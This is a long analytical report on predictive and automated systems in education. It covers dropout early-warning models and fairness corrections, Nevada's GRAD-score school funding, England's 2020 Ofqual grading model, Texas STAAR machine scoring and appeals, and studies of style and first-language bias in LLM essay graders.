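Removing race from the model, the most obvious remedy, barely changes its accuracy and does little to make it fairer. Gándara and colleagues review two earlier tests. At a large research university, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec found that racial gaps in dropout predictions largely persisted with or without race, and the version that included it was slightly fairer. At Virginia's community colleges, Bird and colleagues found that removing race and similar traits changed accuracy by less than 1%. Proxies for race, such as postal code and first language, remain in the data. There may still be good reasons to drop race. The two students who wrote for The Markup, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, were shocked that a state would use the color of their skin to predict their future. But a school that stops collecting data on race altogether can no longer count the model's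 errors by race.

A second remedy is to reweight the training data so that successful students from disadvantaged groups count for more. Gándara and colleagues found that this made little difference. Altering the other variables so that they revealed less about race worked better, especially for Black students. Building a fairness requirement into the training worked best. Gándara and Anahideh report that such methods cut the share of Hispanic graduates whom the model wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%. However, a model can also reduce this error by predicting failure less often, so a college would want to see how many struggling students it now missed. No method removed the gaps for every group on every measure.

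Most of the methods lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. One fairness method raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is odd, since a fairness requirement normally restricts a model. The result would be worth repeating on another dataset before anyone relied on it.

A college can use these training methods only if it controls the training. Many colleges buy their systems because they lack the money and staff to build one. The public share of funding for Ontario's colleges fell from 54% to 32% over about a decade, and McConvey and colleagues describe how such financial pressure pushes institutions toward vendors whose contracts forbid altering the model. Colleges with these contracts can only adjust the scores after receiving them.

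McConvey and colleagues tested six ways of doing that. They could not experiment on the college's real system, so they built a stand-in and treated it as a sealed box. One method set a separate cut-off for each group, so that roughly half of the students in every group would get a flag. The next table shows what happened to domestic and international students. (McConvey and colleagues call a prediction of success "positive", so what they report as false positives are the missed students here.)

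| | Students flagged | Successful students wrongly flagged | Struggling students missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, before | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| International, before | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Domestic, separate cut-offs | 53% | 37% | 16% |
| International, separate cut-offs | 56% | 50% | 9% |

The system missed far fewer struggling students, and the two groups' flag rates became similar. But the gap in false alarms grew from 6 points to 13, and the number of flagged students tripled. The college's advisers could handle flags for between 8% and 25% of students. The researchers chose the target of one half, and a lower target would have been less of a burden. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this version of separate cut-offs than against separate cut-offs in general.

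Another method aimed to make successful men and women equally likely to avoid a flag, and it did so by flagging hardly anyone. The share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. This would look like progress on a dashboard that showed only the targeted measure. McConvey and colleagues call such results "fairness theatre".

Two more methods required specifying which group was disadvantaged, and the researchers' versions used the smaller one. When the researchers compared domestic and international students, the smaller group was the international students, whom the system already flagged less. One of the methods took another 706 of them off the list, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. McConvey and colleagues describe this as helping a group that was already ahead.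 But if a flag brings an adviser's help, the international students were already behind, and the correction took help away from them.

Setting separate cut-offs by race is also legally risky, because it is disparate treatment under American law. Since the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, an American college would struggle to defend such a rule. McConvey and colleagues note that Canadian human rights frameworks allow institutions to use demographic data to promote equity.

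### What happens after a flag

Flagging students may also discourage them, which none of the figures so far account for. EdSurge's *When a Nudge Feels Like a Shove* (2018) describes a student who took a warning as "a sign from God" that she did not belong in school, and left. Mark Milliron, whose company analyzed such systems for colleges, said warnings had worked at some colleges but done substantial harm at others. He advised colleges to test the wording and to send messages about success as well.

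In Wisconsin the labels could affect students only through adults, since Townsend and Newton had never heard of DEWS until a reporter called. Townsend also says a counselor would not recommend her for Advanced Placement classes because her grades had slipped. With encouragement from Newton and her parents, she enrolled anyway and enjoyed the classes. As far as she knows, no algorithm was involved in that advice. But counselors like hers read the DEWS lists, and a red label next to a student's name could easily influence the same decision.

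Studies of whether alerts help students have had mixed results. A controlled study of 73 American schools found less chronic absence and course failure, according to THE Journal's *Study* (2017), but no effect on suspensions or low grade averages, according to Perdomo and colleagues. In one large district, a Harvard study found that an early-warning system improved attendance, but not for low-income students (Education Week, 2024). If that pattern is common, accurate flags could widen the gap they are supposed to close. Research on how schools use the scores is still limited. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for dropout prevention*, found few earlier studies of how using such data relates to graduation.

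Automatic emails are the cheapest response. *Keeping an Eye on Students* evaluated warning emails at a German university and found no significant effect on average. Students who had been active before the warning signed up for fewer exams and got slightly better grades. Inactive students, who most needed a push, did not respond. Dropout rose slightly in programs with a fixed structure.

Flagging a student as at risk may do more harm than good if nobody follows up. The newsletter On EdTech reported an analysis in which flagged students who got no positive follow-up had the highest risk of dropping out, while similar students who received tutoring or praise improved their chances. This could partly be because students who answer an adviser's messages were already more likely to stay. A poor score can also help cause the failure it predicted if it leads a college to spend less on the student,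 which Dutta (2026), in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, calls a self-fulfilling prophecy. The student's record then goes into the next model's data as evidence that the prediction was right.

Following up with flagged students requires staff. At the American average of 376 students per counselor and Wisconsin's 11% flag rate, each counselor would have a list of about 41 students, about 29 of whom would have graduated anyway. A counselor with time for only 15 would have to start at the top of the list, where Wisconsin's scores placed white students ahead of equally at-risk classmates. The list would have about 200 names if flag rates were like those of the separate cut-offs in Ontario.

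Georgia State University chose the more expensive approach. Since 2012 it has checked more than 40,000 undergraduates daily for roughly 800 risk factors, and it added enough advisers to contact flagged students within about 48 hours. It also gave small grants to students who were close to finishing but owed the university money. Dutta reports that graduation rates rose and that gaps by race and income narrowed sharply, in some accounts almost to nothing. These figures come largely from the university itself. Because the advisers and grants arrived alongside the software, nobody can say how much the predictions contributed, though Dutta thinks they mattered less than the advisers or the grants.

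More support does not guarantee the same result elsewhere. *Unpacking Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in a Large-Scale Dropout-Prevention Experiment* reports a randomized trial of a well-established support program with 2,528 students in two disadvantaged urban districts. The overall effect on graduation was small and statistically insignificant. Results varied by site and over time, as did the way the districts ran the program.

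## Allocating funding and grades by formula

Nevada tied school funding to a graduation score much like Wisconsin's. A Wisconsin counselor could disregard a label, but in Nevada a single point can determine whether a school gets about $3,000 extra for a student. England went further in the summer of 2020, when its exam regulator used a statistical model to set the grades that decide who gets into which university. Each government was dividing something scarce, so the algorithm did not cause every loss, and some people would have lost out under any rule.

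### How Nevada's score works

Nevada pays schools a base amount for every student and adds more for students with greater needs. The old law, which Justia's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022) reproduces, counted students as "at-risk" if they qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches, which normally depends on family income. In 2023 the legislature redefined the group as the 20 percent of students who most need help to graduate.

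The state identifies that fifth using the GRAD score from Infinite Campus, whose software already held its student records. *A State Uses AI to Determine School Funding* (Lieberman, 2024) describes a machine-learning model that gives each student a number from 50 to 150, which can change daily. A low number means a high risk of not graduating. The 75 inputs include test scores, attendance, behavior reports, household size and how often students and parents log in to check grades. In early 2024 they also included race and gender, though the company was considering dropping both.

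A family without internet at home will rarely log in, so the score may partly measure the digital divide. If so, Nevada could end up sending their child's school more money. New America's *When Students Get Lost in the Algorithm* (2024) points out that the list of inputs is public but their weights are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much logins matter.

Each October 1, the state finds the cutoff score that separates the lowest 20% of students from the rest. For the 2023–24 school year, the cutoff was 72. A school could receive the full extra payment for a student who scored 72, but nothing extra for one who scored 73. The payment is 35% of the statewide base amount, or $3,294 in fiscal year 2025, according to *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator*, an evaluation by the research organization WestEd (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025).

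Nevada makes this payment for only about 63,000 students, although one-fifth of its 485,000 students would be 97,000. The state pays only for the best-funded category a student belongs to, so it funds the other 34,000 or so as English learners or students with disabilities instead.

The state was also secretive about how it set the cutoffs. *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, from the advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, reports that when members of Nevada's Commission on School Funding asked in March 2022 who had chosen them and why, the education department replied that the information was "proprietary." A professor of educational technology who reviewed the company's 2019 description of the model for Lieberman thought the approach was largely sound.

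Infinite Campus told Nevada that its predictions are right about 95% of the time. About 19% of Nevada students don't graduate on time, so predicting that every student will graduate on time would be right about 81% of the time. The model appears to do much better than that overall, though the company's founder acknowledges that it is less accurate for a third grader than for a ninth grader with a long record in the state.

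### Fewer students, more money each

Published counts of at-risk students under the old rule differ. Educate Nevada Now gives 271,618, after removing students already funded under another category. Lieberman gives 288,000 for the 2022–23 school year and doesn't mention such a deduction, so his figure may include some of those students. By either count, the number fell by more than three-quarters, to about 63,000.

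The state did not cut total funding for at-risk students, which was $198.7 million in 2023–24, or $3,137 for each of roughly 63,000 students. The same money divided among 272,000 students would have been about $730 each. Paying $3,137 for all 272,000 would have cost about $850 million.

Megan Peterson, the state official who oversees school funding, told Lieberman that under the lunch count Nevada could offer only $200 to $300 per student, too little to provide any service. She must have had a smaller pot in mind, since $198.7 million works out at $730 per student. But schools can pool the money across students. A school with 100 students on the old list, 23 of whom fall below the new cutoff (about the state average), would receive $73,000 under the old count and $72,000 under the new one. Either sum might pay for roughly one member of staff.

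The new rule mainly changes which schools get the money. Mater Academy of Nevada runs three charter schools with nearly 4,000 students, almost all of them poor, English learners or both. Its number of students counted as at-risk fell from about 1,700 to 45. At $3,137 each, those 45 students bring in about $141,000. If the same total funding had been split equally among everyone on the old list, Mater would have received about $1.2 million. Its head, Renee Fairless, was considering cuts to after-school tutoring.

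If most of Mater's students are on course to graduate, the money might do more good at a school where most aren't. The lunch count was also a poor guide to need. Federal rules let a school offer free meals to everyone once a quarter of its students qualify, so the count includes children from comfortable families. State officials expected the count to reach 380,000, or 78% of all students, and the Nevada Commission on School Funding (2025) called the measure "overly broad." The count also misses poor teenagers whose families don't apply.

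Critics reply that poverty is a need in itself, whether or not a child is likely to graduate. Fairless describes students who empty the baskets of fruit and muffins that staff provide, and some who have no regular access to a washing machine. Graduation is also a low standard. About 80% of Nevada's low-income students graduated in the year Educate Nevada Now examined, but only 18% of those in grades 3 to 8 were proficient in math. Some students may be on track to graduate only because of tutoring that the earlier funding paid for.

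A compromise would be to pay something for every poor student and more for those with the lowest scores. New America proposes a sliding scale of this kind, and a finance researcher quoted by Lieberman suggests tapering the payment as scores rise. Either would remove the abrupt cutoff at a score of 72, but because neither adds money, the lowest-scoring students would get less than they do now.

### What WestEd found

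Almost all the students on the new list were also on the old one. Tanner and colleagues found that 96% of at-risk students qualified for free or reduced-price lunches. They also looked at direct certification, which identifies poor students by their families' enrollment in assistance programs and so isn't inflated by schools where everyone eats free. It covered 74% of at-risk students, compared with 42% of all students.

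The score does pick out struggling students. Among at-risk students, 70% scored at the lowest of four levels on the state math test, compared with 32% of other students. But about 62% of all students at that level were not on the at-risk list, though schools receive money for some of them under another category. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the score targets the risk of not graduating more precisely than any single category, such as foster care. That conclusion assumes the score is accurate, which they did not test.

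The state identified 46% of Black students as at-risk, 23% of Hispanic students, 9% of white students and 4% of Asian students. Schools receive money for students identified as at-risk, so a school may gain if unfair suspensions lower a Black student's score. The state identified 24% of boys and 17% of girls, and members of the commission questioned the use of gender in the formula, according to the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Meeting Minutes Summary* (2025).

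The list also changes a great deal from year to year. Between 2022–23 and 2023–24 the total fell only slightly, from 63,047 to 60,793, but 29,408 students left the list and 27,154 others joined it. Of those who left, 16,984 left because their scores no longer fell below the cutoff. Most of the others had graduated or left Nevada's public schools. With direct certification, 28% of students would have left the list instead of 47%.

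This turnover can be expensive for a district. The at-risk count in Washoe County, which includes Reno, fell by 1,833 students, or 36%. That drop is worth about $6 million at the 2025 rate. Under direct certification, the count would have fallen by 7%. The payment also lags a year behind the count. One charter school leader told the commission that all three of his eligible students had already graduated.

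Educate Nevada Now calls this "punishing success," because a school that uses the money well can lose it. Its *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* cites an earlier state grant with a similar cutoff, under which parents at one school asked why they shouldn't let results slide for a year to get the money back. Leaving the list doesn't always mean that a student has stopped struggling, which would be a fair reason to move the money. Some of the students who crossed the line had probably just had a better year, and because the share is fixed at 20%, a student can also leave the list because others did worse. Paying for each student for two or three years after a flag would solve much of this problem, but the list would be longer or the payments smaller.

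Nobody has yet shown whether the at-risk money raises achievement. The closest evidence in the WestEd evaluation comes from schools with the state's lowest rating, one star, which get a package of extra support. Tanner and colleagues compared schools just on either side of the one-star line. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, the package raised math scores by 0.33 SD for all students but by 0.20 SD for at-risk students. If the difference is real, this schoolwide support widened the gap between at-risk students and their classmates.

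### Where the rule stands

The statute that the Nevada Legislature (2026) published in April still fixes the at-risk group at 20% of students but lets the State Board of Education choose the measure. The board could therefore drop the GRAD score on its own, but only the legislature can change the 20% figure. According to the Nevada State Board of Education's *Summary Minutes of the Board Meeting* (2025), a board subcommittee examined alternatives that combined direct certification with test scores and took no action.

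The commission voted in March 2024 to remove the one-fifth limit. Two years later, the Nevada Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) still listed this as only one of four possible topics for the single bill the commission may request for the 2027 session. The commission also supports letting students count in more than one category, but only if the state provides new money. Doing this in full would cost about $200 million a year. In *What's behind Nevada's K-12 funding crisis, and how can it be fixed?*, Hernandez (2026) reports that in November 2026 officials were proposing changes to the wider formula to protect districts with falling enrollment.

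### England's 2020 grades

England canceled its exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The government told Ofqual, the exam regulator, to award grades anyway and keep national results close to those of earlier years. Most students heading for university take three A-levels at 18. Passing grades run from A* to E, and universities make offers that depend on the results.

For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have earned and a ranking of all the school's students in that subject. Accepting the teachers' grades would have raised the share of grades at A or A* from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Ofqual therefore kept the rankings but used a model to set the grades for most classes.

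The model began with the school's results in the subject over up to three previous years. It then adjusted them for how well this year's students had done in GCSEs, the exams that English students take at 16:

share at a grade = past share + m × (predicted share this year − predicted share in past years)

Both predictions come from the national relationship between GCSE and A-level results. The multiplier m is the share of this year's students whose GCSE records Ofqual could find.

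Suppose 12% of a school's history students earned an A or A* in past years. Their GCSE results would have predicted 15%, while those of this year's class predict 20%. Ofqual has GCSE records for 80% of this year's class, so the model adds 80% of the 5-point difference to the past share, giving 12% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%, or four students in a class of 25. The model gives those grades to the top four in the teacher's ranking. If the teacher proposed an A or A* for seven students, the fifth, sixth and seventh get a B, however good they are. Finally, Ofqual adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results in line.

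A very strong student at a school with weak past results could therefore miss out on the top grade. If nobody there had earned an A* recently and this year's GCSE results were ordinary, the school would get almost no A*s. A student at the bottom of the ranking might likewise be given a failing grade because someone at the school usually failed.

In Ofqual's test on 2019 data, the model gave roughly six in ten students their exact exam grade in a typical subject, and most of the others were one grade out. This overstated the model's accuracy, because the test had no teachers' rankings and used students' actual exam marks to rank them instead. Exams are unreliable too. Ofqual had earlier estimated that in some essay subjects only a little over half of students get the grade a senior examiner would have given them.

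Ofqual did not publish the full model until results day, August 13. The Royal Statistical Society had offered the help of two experts in the spring, but Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement that they thought would stop them from commenting in public.

### Why private schools gained

The model could not work for small classes. Three years of results from a class of four amount to twelve grades, which are too few to predict the next four. Ofqual therefore used only the teachers' grades where a school had about five or fewer students in a subject. Where a school had more than that, up to about 15, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the model's, giving the teachers' grades less weight as the number of students rose.

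This was statistically reasonable, but teachers' grades were generous on average, and private schools have more small classes and are more likely to teach subjects that few students take, such as Latin. A large state sixth-form college might have 100 students in a subject, all of whom received the model's grades. The share of A and A* grades at sixth-form and further education colleges rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

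| Share of grades at A or A* | 2019 exams | 2020 model | 2020 after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | about 61% |
| State comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | about 33% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 24.1 | 26.8 | about 28 |

Ofqual published its own equality analysis and found no evidence that the process had introduced bias, but it did find that the model had lowered poorer students' grades more. The share of the poorest group with a C or better was 10.4 points below what teachers had proposed, compared with 8.3 points for the richest group. Ofqual attributed this to teachers having been more optimistic about poorer students, and said the final gap between rich and poor was similar to the gap in earlier years.

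That defense is correct but limited. A model built from earlier results will tend to reproduce earlier gaps, so the comparison was always likely to be favorable. The comparison also used group averages. A model could give poor students the right number of As overall but give them to the wrong students, and a student who deserved an A could still miss a place in medicine.

The model gave a lower grade than the teacher in 39% of cases. Students protested, and on August 17 the government and Ofqual agreed to let each student keep the higher of the two grades. This helped strong students at weak schools, but as the table shows, it did not narrow the gap between private schools and comprehensives. Teachers at private schools had also proposed high grades.

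### What a perfect prediction would have changed

Even a perfect score would have removed more than 200,000 Nevada students from the list, because the law funds only a fifth of students. Fewer students would have crossed the cutoff by chance, but those who truly improved would still have lost their funding. The number of students the real score misplaces is unknown without published error rates for each group.

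In England, a perfect model would have given every student the grade they would have earned in the exam. This would have protected outstanding students at weak schools and removed the extra advantage of small classes, though private schools would have stayed far ahead, as they were in 2019. Teachers had proposed 50% more top grades than the exams usually produced, so many students would still have received lower grades than their teachers proposed, and the 39% is therefore not an error rate.

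Other harms came from policy choices that better software would not have fixed. Nevada defined need as the risk of not graduating and decided that a student one point above the cutoff should bring no extra funding. England decided that keeping national results steady mattered more than avoiding misjudgments of individual students. It also exempted small classes from the model without finding a way to check whether their teachers graded too generously. It could have offered more students a quick exam in the autumn before universities filled their places, but that would have delayed the start of the university year.

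To remove its limit, Nevada would need about $650 million more a year, which would cover the full payment for everyone on the old list. The finance chief of Clark County's schools told the commission that nobody would be having the argument if the base amount were $20,000 per student. England could remove its limit on grades in an afternoon because awarding them required no extra funding. But places at popular universities stayed scarce, and the government had to lift its caps on student numbers, including those in medicine, while some universities asked students to wait a year.

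## Machine scoring and feedback on student work

England's 2020 formula gave grades to students who had never sat the exam. An automated scoring engine instead marks what a student wrote, so an excellent essay from a weak school can get an excellent mark. But the engine learns what counts as excellent from human markers, and schools usually judge it by how often it agrees with them. If those markers were unfair to some students, an engine that copied them perfectly would be unfair too.

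### How an engine learns from human marks

Texas uses a scoring engine on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR), which students take every year from third grade into high school. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a study of the reading and writing tests, explains how Cambium Assessment built the engine.

People first mark a sample of answers to a question. Software measures features of each answer, such as spelling, grammar, paragraphing and sentence variety, and others that represent its meaning. A statistical model then finds the combination of features that best predicts the human marks. Cambium holds back 15% of the answers to test the model. Each question needs its own model because an engine trained on one question cannot mark another, a state official told the San Antonio Report.

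A STAAR essay can earn up to three points for ideas and two for conventions, meaning grammar, spelling and punctuation. When people do the marking, two of them read each essay and the state adds their marks together. The engine imitates this with two models, one for each reader. Suppose the first model puts the chances of a 0, 1 or 2 for conventions at 20%, 50% and 30%, and the second puts them at 10%, 60% and 30%. The chance that the two marks add up to 2 is

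0.2 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.39

A total of 3 has a 33% chance and every other total is less likely, so the student gets 2 out of 4.

Under this procedure, the engine need not use the same evidence as a careful reader. If essays with good arguments usually have good spelling, spelling helps to predict the mark for ideas. A student with a strong argument and poor spelling could then lose points twice, once fairly under conventions and once unfairly under ideas. Spelling is probably a worse proxy for reasoning among students who are still learning English.

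### Why agreement does not prove fairness

Developers usually compare an engine with human markers in three ways. Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same mark from both. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalizes large disagreements much more than small ones and allows for agreement by luck:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference between the two marks) ÷ (average squared difference if the same marks were paired at random)

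A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The third measure is the average human mark minus the average engine mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks. It shows whether the engine gives lower or higher marks than people on average.

An engine can score perfectly on all three measures and still be unfair. Suppose two groups of 100 students write essays that all deserve 3 points, but human markers give the second group only 2 because they dislike its dialect. An engine that copied the markers would have 100% agreement, a QWK of 1 and no average difference from the markers in either group, even though every student in the second group lost a point. An engine that correctly gave everyone a 3 would agree with the markers only half the time and have a QWK of zero.

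### Texas switches to machine scoring

In 2023 Texas redesigned its STAAR test to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune reported that machine scoring would save the state about $15 million to $20 million a year that it would otherwise pay human markers. Texas began using the scoring engine in December 2023. According to The Austin Chronicle, the state hired almost 10,000 fewer markers in 2024 than in 2023, for a net saving of about $9.8 million.

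Texas calls its system hybrid scoring. Software marks every answer written in English, then people re-mark at least 25% of them, and their marks replace the software's. People re-mark a random tenth as a check, along with answers the software classifies as unusual and those where it estimates its mark is least likely to match a human's. In spring 2024, the software set the final mark for about 72% of 9.7 million reading and writing answers. People mark all the answers on the Spanish-language version.

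The first results caused alarm because the number of zeros rose. The state offered two explanations: most students who take STAAR in December are retaking it after a low score, and the redesign had changed the criteria for a zero. In December 2022 only a blank answer got a zero, but under the new rules an answer could also get one for lacking structure or evidence. The first explanation does not fit Lewisville, a district near Dallas where some high school students take the test for the first time in December. Its superintendent told the Tribune that zeros had increased drastically there too, and that she couldn't tell whether the question or the engine was the cause.

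The state's study of the following spring gives the engine some support. In the random sample, people gave 47% of fifth-grade essays a zero for ideas, while the engine gave 38% a zero. The engine also gave fewer zeros for ideas than people did in all eight grades. But Cambium had by then retrained the engine on live-test answers, so it may have scored differently in December.

The comparison also leaves out a large group of zeros. The software gives a zero and a code to an essay that has fewer than nine words, mostly copies the question or reading passage, or is written mainly in Spanish. The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) said that answers with such codes would go to human markers, but the spring study shows that answers with six of the nine codes did not. About 10% of all essays, and 16% of those by third graders, got a zero that nobody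 checked. Many of these students surely wrote nothing worth a point, and a random check of a few thousand such essays would show how many.

### The results for different groups

The next table compares the engine's scores with human markers' scores on the essays in the random sample. A plus sign means the engine's scores were higher.

| Students | Same mark for ideas | Engine's average for ideas | Engine's average for conventions |
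|---|---|---|---|
| White | 50.8% | +0.02 SD | −0.03 SD |
| Black | 56.8% | +0.03 SD | −0.01 SD |
| Latino | 55.0% | +0.03 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Economically disadvantaged | 56.2% | +0.03 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Emergent bilingual | 57.3% | +0.04 SD | +0.01 SD |

The scoring engine's marks differed very little from human marks and were, if anything, slightly harsher on white students than on emergent bilingual students, who are still learning English. In ninth grade, its marks for conventions were 0.13 SD lower than human marks for white students and 0.04 SD lower for emergent bilingual students. The engine also agreed with human markers about as often as they agreed with each other. On short answers, it matched the final human mark 87% of the time, while two human markers matched each other 85% of the time.

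These results are good evidence that in spring 2024 the engine added little to any bias the human markers already had. They don't show whether the human markers were fair. They also exclude the automatic zeros, which may have affected some groups of students more than others. Emergent bilingual students wrote 26.8% of the ninth-grade answers checked for one short reading question but only 24.0% of the essays checked, which suggests that their essays were more likely to be excluded.

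The state's limits would have allowed much more bias than the study found. An engine passes if its average score for each group is within 0.15 SD of the human scorers' average for that group. It could therefore score one group 0.15 SD too high and another 0.15 SD too low, a difference of 0.30 SD, and still pass.

### What the appeals show

Districts and parents can ask for a person to rescore an answer. In 2025, the Dallas school district sent 5,420 tests for rescoring and 35% received higher scores, according to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). At Thomas Jefferson High School, where most students come from low-income families, 22 of 59 scores rose and seven students went from failing to passing, which allowed one of them to stay in an athletics class with the basketball team.

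The 35% success rate for appeals depends on which tests a district chooses to appeal, so it is not the engine's error rate. Suppose a district has 10,000 tests, and re-marking would raise the scores of 500 of them, or 5%. If staff appeal the 1,000 scores that look most suspicious, and these include 350 of the 500, then 35% of the appeals will succeed. If staff chose the tests badly, the success rate would be lower with the same engine.

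Rescoring also cannot lower a score. In the state's 2024 study, two trained readers gave different marks on the ideas scale to between 31% and 40% of essays. If half of those differences were upward, rescoring under this rule would raise the scores of about 16% to 20% of essays, even if people had done all the original scoring. In July 2025 a Texas court rejected a lawsuit by several districts partly for this reason. The court wrote that rescoring showed whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right.'"

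Ordinary disagreement between scorers does not explain the third-grade results well. Of about 450 third-grade tests that Dallas sent in for rescoring, 85% received higher scores, and nearly 40% rose by at least 4 points on a 10-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of third-grade appeals succeeded. Differences that large suggest a problem with a question, its rubric or its scoring engine. The state's comparisons between student groups are from the year before, so they cannot rule out such a problem.

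Requests to rescore Texas's STAAR tests rose from 21,620 in spring 2025 to 64,489 in spring 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026), which summarizes figures from the Tribune. More than 13,300 of the 2026 requests led to a higher score. The success rate fell from about 28% to 21%, possibly because districts had appealed their strongest cases first.

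The engine had originally marked 58% of the answers whose scores rose in 2026, and people had marked the other 42%. Since people mark only about a quarter of all answers, their marks seem to be overturned disproportionately often. The system sends them the hardest answers, so this does not mean they are worse markers than the engine. Because people's marks are also overturned, abolishing the engine would not end successful appeals.

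To find the overall error rate, the state would have to re-mark a random sample and count the scores that fell as well as those that rose. Its random tenth is close to this, and is much better evidence than the appeals. Falling scores in general call for the same caution, because Texas changed the questions, the rubric and the formula for rating schools around the time it changed the marking, and an adviser to the state testified that students' achievement had really declined.

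### Who appeals

A rescore costs $50 unless the score goes up. At a 35% success rate, a parent would lose the fee about two times in three. Thomas Jefferson's principal, Ben Jones, thinks few parents at his school would take that risk, and is grateful that the district takes it for them. The unsuccessful Dallas appeals in 2025 would have cost about $176,000. If the fee was still $50 in 2026, districts statewide paid about $2.6 million for unsuccessful appeals that year, which offset part of what the state saved on marking.

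Appeals also take staff time, since somebody has to read the essays and pick out those whose scores are likely to rise. Districts without staff to do this are left with uncorrected errors. Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, sent in 79 tests for rescoring, and about 37% of the scores rose.

Schools have a lot at stake too, because STAAR results help determine the letter grades Texas gives them. If a school gets five failing grades in a row, the state must close it or appoint a board to run its district. In December 2025, rescoring raised the results of 38 schools in Arlington and lifted some from an F to a D. In September 2026, *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reported another round of corrections. If well-staffed districts appeal more often, their schools will look better than equally good schools elsewhere.

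Automated scoring could also change what students learn to write. San Antonio's school district feared that scoring engines would reward formulaic essays and push teachers to teach formulaic writing. An English teacher in Austin has used AI to score practice essays to familiarize her students with automated scoring.

### Marking with a language model

A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can mark a student's answer when a teacher gives it the question, the answer and a rubric describing what each mark requires. It does not need thousands of marked answers to each question, which makes it practical for ordinary homework. A developer can also fine-tune the model, or adjust it, with a few hundred marked examples.

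Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models could ignore style when told to. They wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar mistakes, once in slang and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, trying to keep the content the same. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, marked all the answers out of 10, with instructions not to penalize grammar, informal language or non-standard English.

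| Change to the essay | Points lost with Llama | Points lost with Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming the penalties were much smaller. The only statistically significant one was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. Whether an equation is solved correctly doesn't depend on the student's writing style. Jadhav and colleagues suspect that the models penalize slang because they were trained mostly on formal writing, where slang is rare, and came to associate slang with poor work.

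The essay result is less clear-cut because the researchers wrote the answers and judged for themselves that the content was unchanged. It is hard to turn a careful argument into slang without losing some of its precision. Penalizing style is also fair when style is part of the test, as it is for two of the five points on a STAAR essay. But the instructions here excluded style from the grading, so a teacher who relied on the same instructions would be wrong to assume they had worked.

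### First languages

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 27B model on 480 essays, then tested it on a separate set of 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. There were 1,100 TOEFL essays from speakers of each of 11 languages. Trained human markers had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band, and the model's band matched theirs for 78% of the essays.

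Among essays that humans had placed in the same band, the model gave higher marks to those by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the gap was 0.21 points for low-band essays, 0.33 for medium-band essays and 0.30 for high-band essays. Of the essays that humans had placed in the high band, the model also placed 86% of those by German speakers there, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers, and it put the rest in lower bands. This difference would matter to applicants whose university required a high-band score.

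The model marked Korean speakers lower than average for their band and Spanish speakers higher. Uneven training data does not explain the difference, because the 480 training essays included 56 by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers.

Gayed gives two possible explanations. The bands are wide, so German speakers' essays may really have been better than Japanese speakers' essays in the same band, or the model may react to habits of phrasing or organization that have little to do with quality. His figures for the 11 languages fit the first explanation well. The languages whose speakers got the most generous marks within a band are almost exactly those whose speakers reached the high band most often, with German at the top (61%) and Japanese near the bottom (17%). A group that does better overall will tend to have essays nearer the top of any given band.

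The same pattern would also appear if the model had learned to treat traces of a first language as a sign of ability. It would then mark down an excellent Japanese writer for resembling weaker ones. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by checking the original human marks, which the public data do not include, or by having some of the essays independently re-marked.

### Short answers

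*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) combined 890 results from studies in which language models marked children's short answers to the same ten questions. The models agreed with human markers less on reading questions than on science questions. GPT-type models, which process text in one direction, agreed with human markers less than models that use the words on both sides of each word. Questions that people found easy to mark consistently were not reliably easier for the models. Hardy advises readers to trust the direction of these effects but not their size.

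The analysis measures accuracy and doesn't compare groups of students. It still matters for fairness because teachers' agreement on a question's marks doesn't mean the question is safe to automate. Children's invented spellings may also cause more errors in a model's marking than in a teacher's, which would hurt the youngest and weakest writers most.

Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, changing only the student's race in the prompt. The story got 1 out of 2 when the student was described as White and 0 when described as Black. A chatbot can give the same essay different marks on two tries, so this single pair is weak evidence of bias, and a hundred pairs would be much more convincing.

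### Feedback that depends on the label

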